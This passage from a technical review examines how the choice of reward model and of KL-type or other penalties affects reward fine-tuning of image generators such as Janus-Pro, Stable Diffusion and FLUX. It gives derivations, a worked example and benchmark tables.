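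Results on the 202 image pairs on which Grounding DINO and ORM often tied help explain why these artefacts persist. A reward earned 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the faulty image higher, so guessing would average 0.5. HPSv2 averaged 0.53, the aesthetic predictor 0.42 and ImageReward 0.68. With 202 pairs, HPSv2's result is indistinguishable from guessing, but the aesthetic predictor's is low enough to suggest that it tends to score the faulty images higher.

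Grounding DINO and ORM averaged 0.58 and 0.56. Grounding DINO scored the clean image higher in 46 of the 59 pairs where it did not tie, and ORM did so in 39 of 53. These two rewards therefore seldom score the image with the artefact higher. They usually give both images the same score, so tuning on them does little to push the generator to remove artefacts.

This test does not establish that tuning caused the artefacts. A measure of freedom from artefacts did not rise meaningfully during any of the original runs, as would also be expected if the untuned Janus-Pro already made images with artefacts and tuning did not change this. On EvalAlign, a benchmark of how faithfully images represent reality, the HPSv2 and ORM versions scored slightly below the untuned model at both sizes, and the Grounding DINO version scored slightly above it.

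### Adding one reward to all the others

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and compares the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

score = 1 / (1 + exp(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

If "no" is three times as likely as "yes", the score is 0.75. An automatic procedure revises the question without changing the model's weights. It tries a question on about 200 labelled images, uses the mistakes to write revised questions, and keeps those that predict the labels best. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

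ArtifactReward scored 0.80 on the 202 pairs, higher than every other reward tested. That score may be too high, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether they tested the question on different images from the ones they used to improve it.

They then repeated all the tuning runs with ArtifactReward added. The main comparison uses WISE, a benchmark scored by the multimodal model GPT-4o. Its prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, the picture for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. The overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetic quality at 0.1.

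| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.2783 | – | 0.4685 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.3587 | 0.3799 | 0.4514 | 0.4881 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.3293 | 0.3821 | 0.4689 | 0.4935 |
| ORM | 0.3703 | 0.3964 | 0.4852 | 0.5121 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.3787 | 0.4009 | 0.5161 | 0.5225 |
| Range across the three single rewards | 0.0410 | 0.0165 | 0.0338 | 0.0240 |

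The ranges without ArtifactReward are similar for the two model sizes, but the choice of reward matters more for the 7B model because it determines whether tuning helps or harms. Every reward improved the 1B model by at least 0.05. The 7B model improved by 0.017 with ORM, barely improved with Grounding DINO, and got worse by 0.017 with HPSv2.

Tuning on HPSv2 lowered the 7B model's WISE score, but that result depends on how WISE weights its parts. Consistency and realism fell, while the aesthetic score, which counts for only a tenth of the total, rose from 0.553 to 0.653. With equal weights, the HPSv2 version would score about 0.515, slightly above the untuned model's 0.511 and the Grounding DINO version's 0.502. Users who mainly want attractive pictures could reasonably disagree with users who want accurate ones about which version is best.

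Adding ArtifactReward reduced the range in the total score by 60% for the 1B model and by 29% for the 7B model. The results are less consistent for the separate parts of WISE and for two other benchmarks: LMM4LMM, in which two fine-tuned multimodal models judge visual quality and how well the image matches the prompt, and EvalAlign's measure of faithfulness. Each entry below is the range across HPSv2, Grounding DINO and ORM, before and after adding ArtifactReward.

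| Measure | 1B, before | 1B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE consistency | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| WISE realism | 0.065 | 0.021 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| WISE aesthetic quality | 0.172 | 0.041 | 0.110 | 0.038 |
| LMM4LMM total | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| EvalAlign faithfulness | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.143 |

The choice of reward affected how the pictures looked more than how well they matched the prompt, and ArtifactReward narrowed only the differences in looks. The range across rewards grew slightly on consistency. It barely changed on LMM4LMM and widened on EvalAlign, to more than three times its earlier size for the 7B model. The 7B EvalAlign scores may contain a copying error, since the paper prints identical figures for Grounding DINO and for its mixture with HPSv2. The scores for the three single rewards do not depend on the mixture's row.

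Adding almost any shared reward would narrow the range somewhat. If two generators get half of their reward from the same source, they should end up more alike, even if that half is useless or harmful. The higher scores are therefore better evidence for ArtifactReward than the narrower range is. Adding it raised the scores of all three single-reward versions, at both sizes, on the WISE total, the LMM4LMM total and EvalAlign. Part of the gain in realism probably comes from the similarity between training and testing, since ArtifactReward and WISE both use a multimodal model to rate how realistic an image is.

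Hong and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so the tables do not show how much scores would vary if the training were repeated. The fall in the 7B range from 0.0338 to 0.0240 is based on six single runs, and the difference of 0.0004 between the Grounding DINO version and the untuned model is too small to interpret. They also do not state whether the runs used a KL penalty or how strong it was, so their comparison can show that the choice of reward matters in this set-up, but not whether such a penalty had already reduced the differences.

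### Different winners on different generators

Ban and colleagues used a policy gradient to tune two openly available flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, on single preference rewards. The 10,000 prompts came from users of a public voting site. The generator made 24 images for each prompt, and the algorithm standardised their scores within that group, so a reward's original scale did not affect the size of the updates.

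An independent judge, Gemini-3-flash, compared each tuned model with its untuned version on 1,000 new prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model tuned on PickScore won 52.2% of comparisons, the HPSv3 model 32.9% and the ImageReward model 32.8%. These win rates span more than 19 percentage points, and by this measure two of the three rewards made the generator clearly worse. On FLUX.1-dev, the PickScore model won 60.8% and the HPSv3 model 50.7%.

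These differences are far larger than the variation between rounds of evaluation. The standard deviation of the models' average win rates stayed below 1.2 points across three rounds with different random seeds. But the rounds appear to have used new images from the same tuned models, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

Ban and colleagues also scored the models on two checklists of yes-or-no questions about the prompt. Arena-T2I Hard uses long, demanding prompts, while DPG-Bench uses shorter ones that good generators mostly satisfy.

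| Training reward | SD 3.5 Medium, Arena-T2I Hard | SD 3.5 Medium, DPG-Bench | FLUX.1-dev, Arena-T2I Hard | FLUX.1-dev, DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.328 | 0.894 | 0.446 | 0.902 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.894 | 0.463 | 0.919 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.875 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.894 | 0.425 | 0.910 |
| Range across rewards | 0.072 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.010 |

The paper's text gives the FLUX.1-dev range on Arena-T2I Hard as about 10 points, but the scores for these three rewards differ by at most 4.3. The ranges are about four times as wide on the hard prompts as on the easier ones. On DPG-Bench, most models already satisfy about nine in ten questions, which leaves little room for any reward to do better. A researcher who used only an easy benchmark could conclude that the reward hardly mattered.

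Tuning with HPSv3 gave the lowest score on Arena-T2I Hard for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the highest for FLUX.1-dev. Its lead over PickScore on FLUX.1-dev is only half a point. The stronger evidence is that HPSv3 put Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium well below its untuned score but raised FLUX.1-dev above its own. Together with the inpainting results, this suggests that a ranking of rewards measured on one generator may not hold for another. If so, developers would have to repeat the comparison for each generator they tune.

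Over 1,000 training steps, tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by about 33% but lowered the share of checklist questions its images satisfied by about 14%. Tuning on the checklist instead raised the checklist score by 8% but did not improve PickScore or HPSv3. The trade-off was milder on FLUX.1-dev, where tuning on PickScore lowered the checklist score by 1.1% and tuning on the checklist lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

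ImageReward did poorly in a different way. The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned with ImageReward satisfied as many checklist questions as the untuned model but lost two-thirds of the direct comparisons. Those comparisons also cover realism, visual quality and artefacts, so the tuning probably made the images look worse.

People also saw differences between the versions. Ban and colleagues collected 1,899 human votes comparing a version tuned on both PickScore and the checklist with each of the others. The combined version beat the untuned model in 55.9% of votes, the PickScore version in 56.2%, the HPSv3 version in 63.0% and the ImageReward version in 95.5%. By this measure, the PickScore version was about as good as the untuned model, the HPSv3 version was somewhat worse, and the ImageReward version was much worse. Gemini-3-flash had rated the HPSv3 and ImageReward versions equally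 against the untuned model. The human and Gemini-3-flash percentages are not directly comparable because the opponents differ, but Gemini-3-flash may have understated how much the choice of reward mattered to people.

The Stable Diffusion runs used a KL penalty of strength 0.01, and the FLUX.1-dev runs used none. The choice of reward still made more difference on Stable Diffusion, on both Arena-T2I Hard and DPG-Bench. The generators and the length of training also differed, so this doesn't show that the penalty increased reward sensitivity. Testing the penalty's effect would require training the same generator on the same rewards with and without it.

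## Why should staying close to the original model make the reward matter less?

A penalty for moving away from the reference model pulls every tuned version of a generator toward the same starting point. Two versions that stay close to that point must also be close to each other, even if they were tuned on very different rewards. For the KL penalty, a short derivation guarantees this closeness, but the guarantee is weak for the rewards developers use in practice.

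### The penalised objective

For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the tuned generator makes image x, and let p_ref(x) be the probability under the reference model. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution p that maximises

(average of r(x)) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

Here r is the reward, β is the penalty strength, and the average is over images from the tuned generator. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the same images. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when the tuned generator often makes images that the reference model almost never makes.

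*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses one penalty to keep images both varied and close to the reference model. The penalty equals the average of log p(x) minus the average of log p_ref(x). It rises when the generator concentrates on a few images, which raises the first average, or makes images that are unlikely under the reference model, which lowers the second. A penalty measured against a uniform distribution would also protect variety, but it would not keep the images realistic.

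The divergence penalty protects variety only weakly. A generator that makes only the best tenth of the reference model's images, in their original proportions, has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from that model. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023 units of reward.

The objective has an exact solution:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the reference model's images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rearrange it as r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) + β log Z and put this into the objective. The terms with p_ref cancel and leave

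β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best p is p*.

The ideal tuned generator is therefore the reference model with its images reweighted. If one image scores β higher than another, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e (about 2.7). Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing because Z absorbs it, so the arbitrary zero point of a preference reward is harmless here.

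### A bound on the effect of the reward

Suppose two rewards, r₁ and r₂, differ by at most ε on every image, and let p₁ and p₂ be the solutions for the same β. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = (r₁(x) − r₂(x))/β − (log Z₁ − log Z₂).

The first term on the right is at most ε/β in size. For the second, exp(r₁(x)/β) is at most exp(ε/β) times exp(r₂(x)/β) on every image, so Z₁ is at most exp(ε/β) times Z₂. The same argument with the rewards swapped gives the opposite inequality, and log Z₁ and log Z₂ therefore differ by at most ε/β. Together, the two terms give

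|log p₁(x) − log p₂(x)| ≤ 2ε/β.

With ε = 0.1 and β = 2, the bound is 0.1, so swapping the rewards changes the probability of any image by a factor of at most 1.11. The average score from any judge that never gives negative scores changes by at most the same factor. A larger β tightens both limits.

A constant gap between the rewards does not change the solutions, so it does not have to count towards ε. If one reward is always about 20 points higher than another, subtracting 20 before comparing them gives a much smaller ε and a tighter bound.

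The derivation assumes that training reaches the exact solution, p*. A real run stops before reaching it, and the network may be unable to represent it. But even the exact solution can depend heavily on the reward, because the bound uses the largest disagreement between rewards on any image.

### Disagreement on unusual images

A learned reward is estimated from a limited set of images. Uehara and colleagues cite a standard result that its average squared error shrinks as the training set grows, but this result holds only for images like those in the training set. Two preference rewards can give similar scores to typical pictures and very different scores to a picture unlike anything in either training set, so their average disagreement may be small while ε is large.

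Reward tuning makes this worse because it favors images with high scores, including those the reward overrates. The highest-scoring images may therefore be unlike those the reward was trained on, as probably happened when Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2.

The factor p_ref(x) in the solution gives some protection. Suppose the reference model makes a strange image a billion times less often than an ordinary one. The tuned generator makes the strange image more often than the ordinary one only if the strange image's reward is higher by more than β · log(10⁹), or about 20.7β. That gap is about 41 points at β = 2 but only about 0.21 at β = 0.01.

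Uehara and colleagues distinguish a tiny penalty from no penalty. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the solution concentrates on the highest-scoring image that the reference model can make. When β equals zero, the search is no longer limited to images that model can make, so the highest-scoring image may not be a natural picture. In practice the difference is less sharp, because a sampler that draws from normal distributions gives almost every image some tiny probability.

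Their argument also assumes that the reward is accurate on the reference model's images, because both learned from similar data. This is doubtful for preference rewards, which are often trained on images from other generators. HPSv2, for instance, could not reliably tell Hong and colleagues' clean images from their faulty ones. If the reference model already makes faulty images fairly often and the reward overrates them, staying close to that model does not remove the error.

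### A worked example

Suppose that, for some prompt, 50% of a reference model's images are ordinary, 40% are good and 10% have artefacts. Reward 1 scores these groups 0, 1 and 0, and Reward 2 scores them 0, 1 and 3. The rewards differ by only 0.3 on average over the reference model's images, but ε is 3.

At β = 2, reward 2 gives ordinary images a weight of 0.5, good images 0.4 · exp(1/2) = 0.659, and images with artefacts 0.1 · exp(3/2) = 0.448. The total is 1.608, so images with artefacts make up 0.448/1.608, or 27.9%. The same calculation gives the other entries.

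| Penalty strength β | Artefacts, reward 1 | Artefacts, reward 2 | Good images, reward 1 | Good images, reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 10.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 12.5% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 27.9% | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 92.1% | 83.1% | 6.7% |

At β = 0.5, training with reward 1 nearly eliminates artefacts, while training with reward 2 produces them in nine images out of ten. At β = 10, the share of images with artefacts differs by only 2.9 percentage points between the two rewards.

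But at β = 10 the generator has learned very little. Even with reward 1, which ranks all three groups sensibly, the share of good images rises only from 40% to 42.4%. The choice of reward no longer matters because tuning now has little effect. Experimenters who find a narrower range across rewards under a penalty must therefore also report how much the tuned models improved.

The intermediate setting, β = 2, loses part of the gain from reward 1 and part of the protection against reward 2. Reward 1 raises the share of good images by 12 points, less than a third of its gain at β = 0.5, while reward 2 nearly triples the share of artefacts. Conservative training can limit the damage from a bad reward, but no value of β makes reward 2 useful here. With reward 2, the share of good images peaks at about 42%, near β = 3.5.

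The example also shows how loose the bound can be. At β = 2, 2ε/β is 3, so the bound allows the share of artefacts to change by a factor of 20, but it actually changes by a factor of 3.5. Subtracting 1.5 from every score of reward 2 reduces ε to 1.5 without changing the solution, and the bound then allows a factor of 4.5.

### Rewards on different scales

The solution depends only on r/β. Multiplying every score by 100 therefore has the same effect as dividing β by 100. Some papers multiply HPSv2 scores by 100, so a β that restrains tuning on the original scores may hardly restrain it on the scaled ones.

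The size of the reward gain relative to β limits how far tuning can move the model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so the optimal model must gain at least enough average reward to offset its own penalty. That penalty is β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so the divergence cannot exceed the reward gain divided by β. Tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised its HPSv2 score by roughly 0.08. With β = 0.1, a gain of that size limits the divergence to 0.8. If the same scores were multiplied by 100 and β stayed the same, the gain would be 8 and the limit 80, which is practically no limit.

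An experiment that uses the same β for PickScore and HPSv2 does not restrain both generators equally. The reward with the larger scale can move its generator further from the original model, so part of the measured difference between the rewards may come from their difference in scale.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives preference rewards a common unit, which PickScore already uses. At β = 1, a PickScore gap of 1 multiplies the higher-scoring image's probability relative to the other's by 2.7, which matches the odds that people prefer it. Published HPSv2 scores would first have to be multiplied by the factor used in training. An object counter has no such unit because its scores do not come from human choices.

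Researchers often set the strength of the penalty by trial and error. *ROCM* (Shekhar and Zhang, 2025) reports a good balance when the penalty is about a tenth as large as the reward. This rule is easy to apply, but it works badly for rewards with an arbitrary zero point. For a PickScore of 20, it allows a penalty of 2, which may be more than tuning could add to the score.

In methods that send the reward's gradient through the sampler, the balance between reward and penalty also depends on how steeply the score changes with the pixels, and two rewards with the same range can differ in steepness. Clark and colleagues say they weighted the rewards in their mixture unevenly, from 10 for PickScore down to 0.05 for the aesthetic predictor, because the gradients differ in size. They tried a few settings and chose these weights by the quality of the images.

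Many policy-gradient methods instead standardise rewards within each prompt's group of images, as Ban and colleagues did. The algorithm that Passaro and colleagues use replaces each reward r with

A = (r − mean of the group) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Standardising rewards makes their units irrelevant but lets the effective strength of the penalty vary from prompt to prompt. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ, while leaving the penalty unchanged, is equivalent to using a penalty strength of βσ on the original rewards. If β = 0.1, the effective strength is 0.002 for a prompt whose images have HPSv2 scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, but 0.0002 for a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.002. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original rewards, on prompts where the reward barely distinguishes the images and the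 differences may be mostly noise.

The penalty's effective strength can also change during training. As tuning makes images from one prompt more alike, σ falls and the penalty has less effect. If all the scores become equal, only the penalty affects training.

The order of the calculations also matters. If an algorithm subtracts the penalty from each image's reward and then standardises the result, it divides both parts by the same number, so the balance between them still depends on the reward's units.

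Standardising also gives an unreliable reward the same spread as a reliable one, without making it more accurate. A comparison with standardised rewards and a common β is fairer than one with raw scores, but some rewards may still move their generators further from the reference model than others. A researcher could report this distance for every run, or choose β separately for each reward so that the distances match.

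### Penalising the sampling steps

The KL divergence in the objective compares finished images. A diffusion model does not give the probability of a finished image, because many different chains of noisy images can end in the same picture. In *DPOK*, Fan and colleagues instead penalise the difference between the two models at every sampling step. They prove that

KL(finished images) ≤ sum over steps of the average KL(one step).

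The probability of a whole chain is the product of its step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. If both models start from the same noise distribution, the KL divergence between their chains is exactly the sum on the right. Looking only at the finished images discards the intermediate steps, and discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the finished images is at most this sum.

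Each step draws the next image from a normal distribution. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ_t and means μ and μ_ref, the divergence is

‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²).

The mean of each denoising step is a fixed combination of the current noisy image and the network's noise prediction. Both models receive the same noisy image, so their means differ only because their predictions differ. Each step's penalty is therefore the squared difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a known number for that step. If the means differ by a fifth of σ_t at each of 50 steps, each step contributes 0.02, and the divergence between the distributions of finished images is at most 1.

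During tuning, the program runs the frozen reference model on the noisy images that the tuned model produces. It subtracts one model's predictions from the other's, squares the differences and adds them up. This takes extra computation but needs no new data. Fan and colleagues leave one term out of the exact gradient to make training more efficient.

The bound can be loose. Passaro and colleagues point out that the penalty grows when the sampler takes different intermediate steps, even if it produces the same finished images with the same probabilities. They keep the penalty for stability but add one that compares the finished images directly.

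This slack disappears at the ideal solution. Uehara and colleagues prove that the ideal tuned sampler reaches each finished image by the same distribution of routes as the reference model, and differs only in how often it produces each image. Since the routes add nothing to the penalty, penalising the steps and penalising the finished images give the same p*.

Their proof lets training change the distribution of the starting noise as well as the steps. This matters when the starting noise largely determines the picture. If some starting points nearly always lead to poor images, the ideal sampler would start from them less often. Many methods keep the original noise distribution, so the sampler can only steer those paths towards better images, and its best result under the penalty on the steps may differ from p*.

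For flow models, the usual penalty is the average of ‖v − v_ref‖², where v and v_ref are the velocities predicted by the tuned and reference models. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise at each step and the noise levels are weighted suitably, this penalty equals the divergence between the two models' sampling chains. Passaro and colleagues note that the connection between penalty and divergence is weaker for some faster methods, which add noise to finished images instead of following the sampler's steps and use weights chosen empirically.

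Their own algorithm pulls the velocity towards the reference model with strength β, while each generated image pushes it in proportion to A/α. For a given batch, the pull and the push balance when the velocity's shift from the reference model is proportional to 1/(αβ). A paper's value of β therefore means little without its value of α.

Reward-weighted regression on a fixed set of reference images needs a different way to keep the tuned model close to the original, and Fan and colleagues tried two. The first adds a constant γ to every reward, which makes the training weights more equal. Images with rewards of 0.2 and 1.0 normally have weights in the ratio 1 to 5, but with γ = 1 the ratio is 1 to 1.7. This method is derived from KL(p_ref ‖ p), which averages over the reference model's images and penalises the tuned model if it stops making them. The second adds the squared difference between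 the two models' predictions to the training loss. Fan and colleagues preferred the second because it improved visual quality more.

Generators that need only a few steps can use similar penalties. In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) give the tuned and frozen models the same noisy input and penalise the squared difference between the clean images they predict. They add a second penalty that compares average predictions at intermediate noise levels. When they raise the weight of the reward, they raise the weight of the squared difference in proportion, so only the second penalty loses influence relative to the reward, and some restraint remains at every setting.

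### Other measures of distance

KL is an f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the reference model's images, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL. Shekhar and Zhang compared several alternatives in consistency models that generate each image in eight steps.

The penalties have these forms for a step whose means differ by d and whose standard deviation is σ. The last column gives the β that worked best.

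| Penalty | Value for one step | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| KL | d²/(2σ²) | 0.0001 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1 − exp(−d²/(8σ²)) | 0.5 |
| Fisher divergence | d²/σ⁴ | 0.00005 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | No simple formula; estimated from samples | 2,000 |

The paper's Hellinger formula is missing a minus sign in the exponent, which would make the penalty negative. The main equation also adds the penalty to the reward, though the training algorithm correctly subtracts it.

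For small changes, the Hellinger penalty is a quarter of the KL penalty. As the means move further apart, the KL penalty grows without limit, while the Hellinger penalty for one step never exceeds 1. Shekhar and Zhang penalise seven of the eight steps, so with β = 0.5 the total Hellinger penalty is at most 3.5 units of reward. If a generator can gain more than this by moving away from the reference model, the penalty does little to keep it close.

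Fisher divergence, which is not strictly an f-divergence, differs from KL in how it weights the steps. With the β values in the table, the two penalties are equal at σ = 1, but the Fisher penalty is four times as large at σ = 0.5. It therefore restrains the later, less noisy steps more than KL does, and these steps determine much of the fine detail.

The best penalty strengths (β) range from 0.00005 to 2,000, a factor of 40 million. For small changes, Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of KL, so a β of 2,000 should restrain the model five million times more than the chosen KL penalty. Such a large gap suggests that the scale also depends on something outside the formulas, possibly whether the code sums or averages squared differences over all the numbers in an image. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about which run was more conservative by comparing β between penalties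 or between papers.

The choice of f also changes the ideal solution. With a general f applied to the finished images, the solution satisfies f′(p(x)/p_ref(x)) = (r(x) − c)/β wherever p(x) is positive, with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only KL gives the exponential formula, so the 2ε/β bound does not carry over to the other penalties.

A flow model that samples without added noise needs another approach, because the formula for a step's KL divides by σ², which is zero. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *DPOK*) uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂. One collection of images can be turned into another by moving each image to a new place in the space of pixel values, and W₂² is the smallest possible average of the squared distances moved. Slightly changing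 the images' brightness gives a small W₂, even if the two collections have no image exactly in common.

They prove that

W₂² ≤ e^(2L) · ∫ average of ‖v − v_ref‖² dt,

where the integral runs over the whole path from noise to image. L measures how sharply the reference model's velocity can change when the current image changes: moving the image by a distance d changes the velocity by at most L · d.

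The proof follows both models from the same starting noise. Any difference in their velocities separates the two images. Once the images are apart, the velocities can differ further because the models now receive different inputs. This second effect can enlarge an early separation by a factor of up to e^L, so the squared distance can grow by a factor of up to e^(2L).

This factor is about 7 for L = 1, 22,000 for L = 5 and 485 million for L = 10. A neural network's velocity may change sharply in places, so the guarantee can be very weak even when the measured difference in velocities is small. The training loss omits the factor and adds only α · ‖v − v_ref‖², where α sets the penalty's strength. In practice, this is the same velocity penalty that other researchers justify through KL.

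Because W₂ is a true distance, two tuned models that are each within a distance D of the reference model are within 2D of each other, however strongly their rewards disagree. Staying close to the reference model therefore limits how much the choice of reward can change the images. But this limits only how different the images are, and both models could still be worse than the reference model.

### Stopping early and scaling down the update

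Training can also stay conservative without a penalty if it ends before the generator has moved far. Fan and colleagues analyse an idealised form of reward-weighted regression that makes the connection with β exact. In each round, the generator makes new images, gives each a weight of exp(τ · r(x)), and learns the weighted distribution perfectly. The number τ controls how strongly the reward affects one round. After N rounds, the distribution is proportional to

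p_ref(x) · exp(Nτ · r(x)).

This is the solution of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(Nτ). In the example with three groups of images, if τ is 0.1, one round gives the same result as β = 10, five rounds as β = 2, and twenty rounds as β = 0.5. With reward 2, the share of images with artefacts would be 12.5% after one round, 27.9% after five and 92.1% after twenty. If training never stopped, the generator would make only the images with the highest reward.

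Real training does not follow this path exactly, because the network learns each round imperfectly and some changes are easier to learn than others. Early stopping also has its own version of the scale problem, because the same number of steps can move the generator further from the reference model with one reward than with another.

Developers also need a way to decide when to stop training. The training reward is a poor guide because it may keep rising after the images have started to deteriorate. In the run on animal prompts described earlier, a separate check for the requested animal was needed to reveal the decline. Without such a check, a developer would have had to inspect the images or guess when to stop.

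Developers who use LoRA can adjust the model's distance from the original after training by multiplying the added matrices by a number s between 0 and 1. They can try another value of s without further training, but they need to generate new images to evaluate it.

For small updates, the network's predictions change roughly in proportion to s, so the squared differences in the step penalties change roughly in proportion to s². Halving the update therefore leaves about a quarter of the penalty. If scaling the matrices by s also scaled the change in log p(x) by s, the result would be the ideal solution for β/s. For example, setting s = 0.25 would turn the solution for β = 0.5 into the one for β = 2. This is not guaranteed for large updates to a neural network, but it explains why scaling down the update can act like a stronger penalty.

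Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty, early stopping and LoRA scaling to limit overfitting to the reward, and found that scaling worked best. Developers can also combine LoRA scaling with the other methods. For few-step generators, Jacq and colleagues found that adding a squared-difference penalty to DRaFT gave much better images than using LoRA alone. LoRA restricts the form of an update but not its size.

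## Do penalised models vary less from one reward to another?

Answering this question requires training one generator on several rewards, each with and without a penalty. In March 2025, Shekhar and Zhang published results of this kind for ROCM, their method for tuning consistency models. Most of their penalties narrowed the range of scores across rewards while the models improved. Two other comparisons are less direct. One comes with a claim that its method suits any reward but no scores to test that claim, and the other covers only two rewards.

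### Four rewards and four penalties

ROCM sends the reward's gradient back through all eight of the generator's steps. The generator was a consistency version of Dreamshaper v7, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Shekhar and Zhang tuned it with LoRA on PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor. They trained five models for each reward, one without a penalty and one with each of the KL, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and Fisher penalties, for 20 in total.

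Training used 4,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, and evaluation used 500 validation prompts from the same source. The tables leave out each model's score on its own training reward. Two judges, ImageReward and BLIPScore, were not used to train any of the models, so their scores can be used to compare all four rewards. BLIPScore uses the BLIP network to measure how well an image matches its prompt.

These are the ImageReward scores. The untuned generator scored 0.023.

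| Training reward | No penalty | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Hellinger | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.163 | 0.485 | 0.513 | 0.472 | 0.431 |
| HPSv2 | 0.298 | 0.651 | 0.498 | 0.610 | 0.540 |
| CLIPScore | 0.039 | 0.334 | 0.225 | 0.444 | 0.359 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.186 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.488 |
| Average | 0.172 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.514 | 0.455 |
| Range across rewards | 0.259 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.166 | 0.181 |

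The Hellinger and Fisher penalties narrowed the range by about a third, while KL and Jensen-Shannon widened it slightly. All four raised the average a great deal. With a KL penalty, even the worst reward (CLIPScore, 0.334) gave a better model than the best reward without a penalty (HPSv2, 0.298). The same held for Hellinger and Fisher. A developer who had to pick a reward blindly would be better off with a KL penalty, even though the choice of reward still moved the ImageReward score by 0.317.

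Without a penalty, the range was 1.7 times the average gain over the untuned model, so the choice of reward mattered more than the tuning itself. The range was about 0.7 times the average gain with KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties, 0.4 times with Fisher and 0.3 times with Hellinger.

The next table gives the ranges for the other five judges. The BLIPScore range covers four rewards, and each of the others covers three. The HPSv2 figures are the paper's divided by ten, because the paper prints them at ten times the reward's usual scale in these results.

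| Judge | No penalty | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Hellinger | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIPScore | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| PickScore | 0.278 | 0.270 | 0.512 | 0.197 | 0.143 |
| HPSv2 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.581 | 0.168 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| CLIPScore | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

With ImageReward included, the penalised models had a narrower range in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The Hellinger and Fisher penalties narrowed the range for all six judges, KL for five, and Jensen-Shannon for only three. KL's narrowing on PickScore, from 0.278 to 0.270, is too small to mean much.

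The KL penalty narrowed the range of aesthetic scores from both ends. Without it, the model tuned on HPSv2 scored 6.538, the highest of any model in the study, while the model tuned on PickScore scored 5.957, below the untuned generator's 6.005. With the penalty, they scored 6.394 and 6.301 respectively. The unpenalised HPSv2 model's high aesthetic score came with the lowest CLIPScore in the study, 0.247, compared with 0.254 for the untuned generator.

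The penalised models still learned, so the penalties did not make the reward matter less simply by preventing learning. Each of the 16 penalised models has five scores from judges other than its own reward, and 79 of these 80 scores are higher than the untuned generator's. The exception is the model tuned on CLIPScore with the Jensen-Shannon penalty, which scored 21.157 on PickScore, against 21.181 before tuning. Without a penalty, only 15 of 20 such scores were higher.

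### How much weight the grid can bear

The 24 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same four unpenalised models and the judges overlap. Shekhar and Zhang report no repeated training runs, so one unlucky run could affect a whole column.

The ranges depend heavily on CLIPScore. Training on it gave the lowest ImageReward score with every penalty and with none. Without CLIPScore, the ImageReward range across the other three rewards is 0.135 with no penalty and 0.138 with the Hellinger penalty, so Hellinger's apparent benefit on this judge comes entirely from CLIPScore performing less poorly. With Jensen-Shannon, by contrast, leaving out CLIPScore narrows the range from 0.288 to 0.035, the smallest of all. With so few rewards, adding or removing one can reverse the ranking of the penalties.

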